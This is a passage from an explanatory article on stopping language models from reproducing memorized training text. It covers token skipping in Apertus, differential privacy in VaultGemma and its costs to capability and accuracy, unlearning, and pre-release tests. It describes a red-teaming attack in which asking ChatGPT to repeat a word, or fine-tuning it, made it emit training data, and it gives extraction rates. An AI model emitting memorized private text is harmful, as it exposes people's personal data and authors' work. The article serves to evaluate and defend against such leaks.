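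Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this effectively prevented Apertus from reciting training text, even text it had seen 128 times, without reducing its performance on other tasks. They describe their evaluation as the first at this scale. The result is encouraging, but exact matching is a lenient test of a method designed to prevent verbatim recall. A model that gets one word wrong could still reproduce much of the surrounding passage, and if training skips one token of a phone number, the model is still trained on most of the digits.

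### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

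Training normally updates a model by combining the adjustments computed from many examples. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's adjustment and then adds random noise to the total, so that the effect of one example is hard to distinguish from the noise. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means stronger protection.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. If one sequence contains the only copy of a private letter, and a model trained without that sequence would write the letter's text once in a billion attempts, then a model trained with it would do so at most about 7.5 times in a billion. This limit is the original probability multiplied by e², which is about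 7.4, plus δ.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated text, because each copy counts as a separate example. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times. For seven copies, the worst-case factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the bound in the letter example rises from 7.5 in a billion to roughly one in a thousand. For a passage that thousands of websites repeat, the bound is useless. This weakness may be acceptable for privacy, since widely repeated text is rarely secret, but the guarantee gives little assurance to a popular book's author.

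VaultGemma did better in practice than this worst case. Its developers tested about a million training samples by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each and comparing its output with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount. They also warn against applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, since that does not remove what the model memorized in pre-training. ChatGPT could still have leaked web pages if only its fine-tuning had used differential privacy.

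Private training makes models much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short description, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

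Private models also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles, and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia articles supported. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2, which predates those articles, scored 39.1%. An ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, so differences in training data do not explain the gap, though that model is about twice VaultGemma's size.

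Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how much repetition a private model needs to learn them. When ε was 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. That threshold probably does not apply to larger training runs. VaultGemma has a much stricter ε and still answers some trivia questions, partly because it trained in batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduce the effect of the noise. Still, a limit that prevents a model from learning a stranger's address from one page also makes it harder to learn a fact that appears on only a few pages.

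### Unlearning

A developer who discovers memorized text after training can try to remove it by unlearning, which means training the model further to stop producing that text. This takes far less computation than training a new model. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) proposes using unlearning to remove sensitive strings, such as an author's name and email address in a copyright notice, from models that write code.

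It is hard to show that unlearning has removed a passage from a model. The paper tests for discoverable memorization by prompting a model with a passage's usual opening, and ChatGPT's model nearly passed that test even on strings it had already leaked. An unlearned model could also pass while still retaining the text. A stronger check would be to fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated documents, which restored much of ChatGPT's recall, and then test for the strings again. Unlearning also covers only the passages the developer knows to list.

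### Which tests would have found the problem

The researchers who discovered the repetition attack recommend that developers test the base model, the chat model and the deployed system, using both their own staff and outside testers. Ordinary use was not an adequate substitute for this testing. The researchers estimated that people had probably spent more than a billion hours with ChatGPT, yet as far as they knew, nobody had noticed that it could emit training data at such a high rate.

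They also acknowledge an objection to testing base models, which is that a fault in the base model need not appear in the product. For example, a model trained on the open web can obviously write hate speech, and chat training is meant to prevent that. If ChatGPT began to write hate speech, nobody would say that tests of its base model should have predicted it.

The same is true of memorization, but testing the base model also identifies particular passages that the model has stored, which the developer can then try to extract from the chat model. Nasr and colleagues recommend using real openings from the training data for such tests.

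The later experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo and the instruct model suggest what each kind of test would have found before release:

| Test | Later result | Who could have run it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Random web text, chat model | 0.02% of output tokens copied | Anyone with early access to the model |
| True openings, chat model | 3.5% of leaked strings completed | OpenAI, which had the training data |
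| True openings, base model | 75% of leaked strings completed by the instruct model, the nearest stand-in | OpenAI |
| Repeated words, deployed system | About 3% of output tokens copied | Anyone with early access who thought of it |
| Fine-tuning the chat model to continue text | 4% to 17% of output tokens copied | OpenAI, which opened fine-tuning to customers in August 2023 |

The most practical choice would have been to prompt the base model with the openings of real training passages, since this required no new attack and OpenAI had both the model and the data. A random sample of training text would have given a figure much lower than 75%, but probably still high enough to show that the model had memorized a lot. This test would not have revealed that asking the chat model to repeat a word could make it output training text. Finding that required testing the chat model or the deployed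 system, and the tester would have had to think of such an odd request.

OpenAI may have run some of these tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, but it has not published an account of how it checked the model. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the model went through a privacy analysis, because OpenAI described one for GPT-4. Outsiders could not test gpt-3.5-turbo's base model, which was unreleased, but they can run every test in the table on Apertus, whose developers published the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data.
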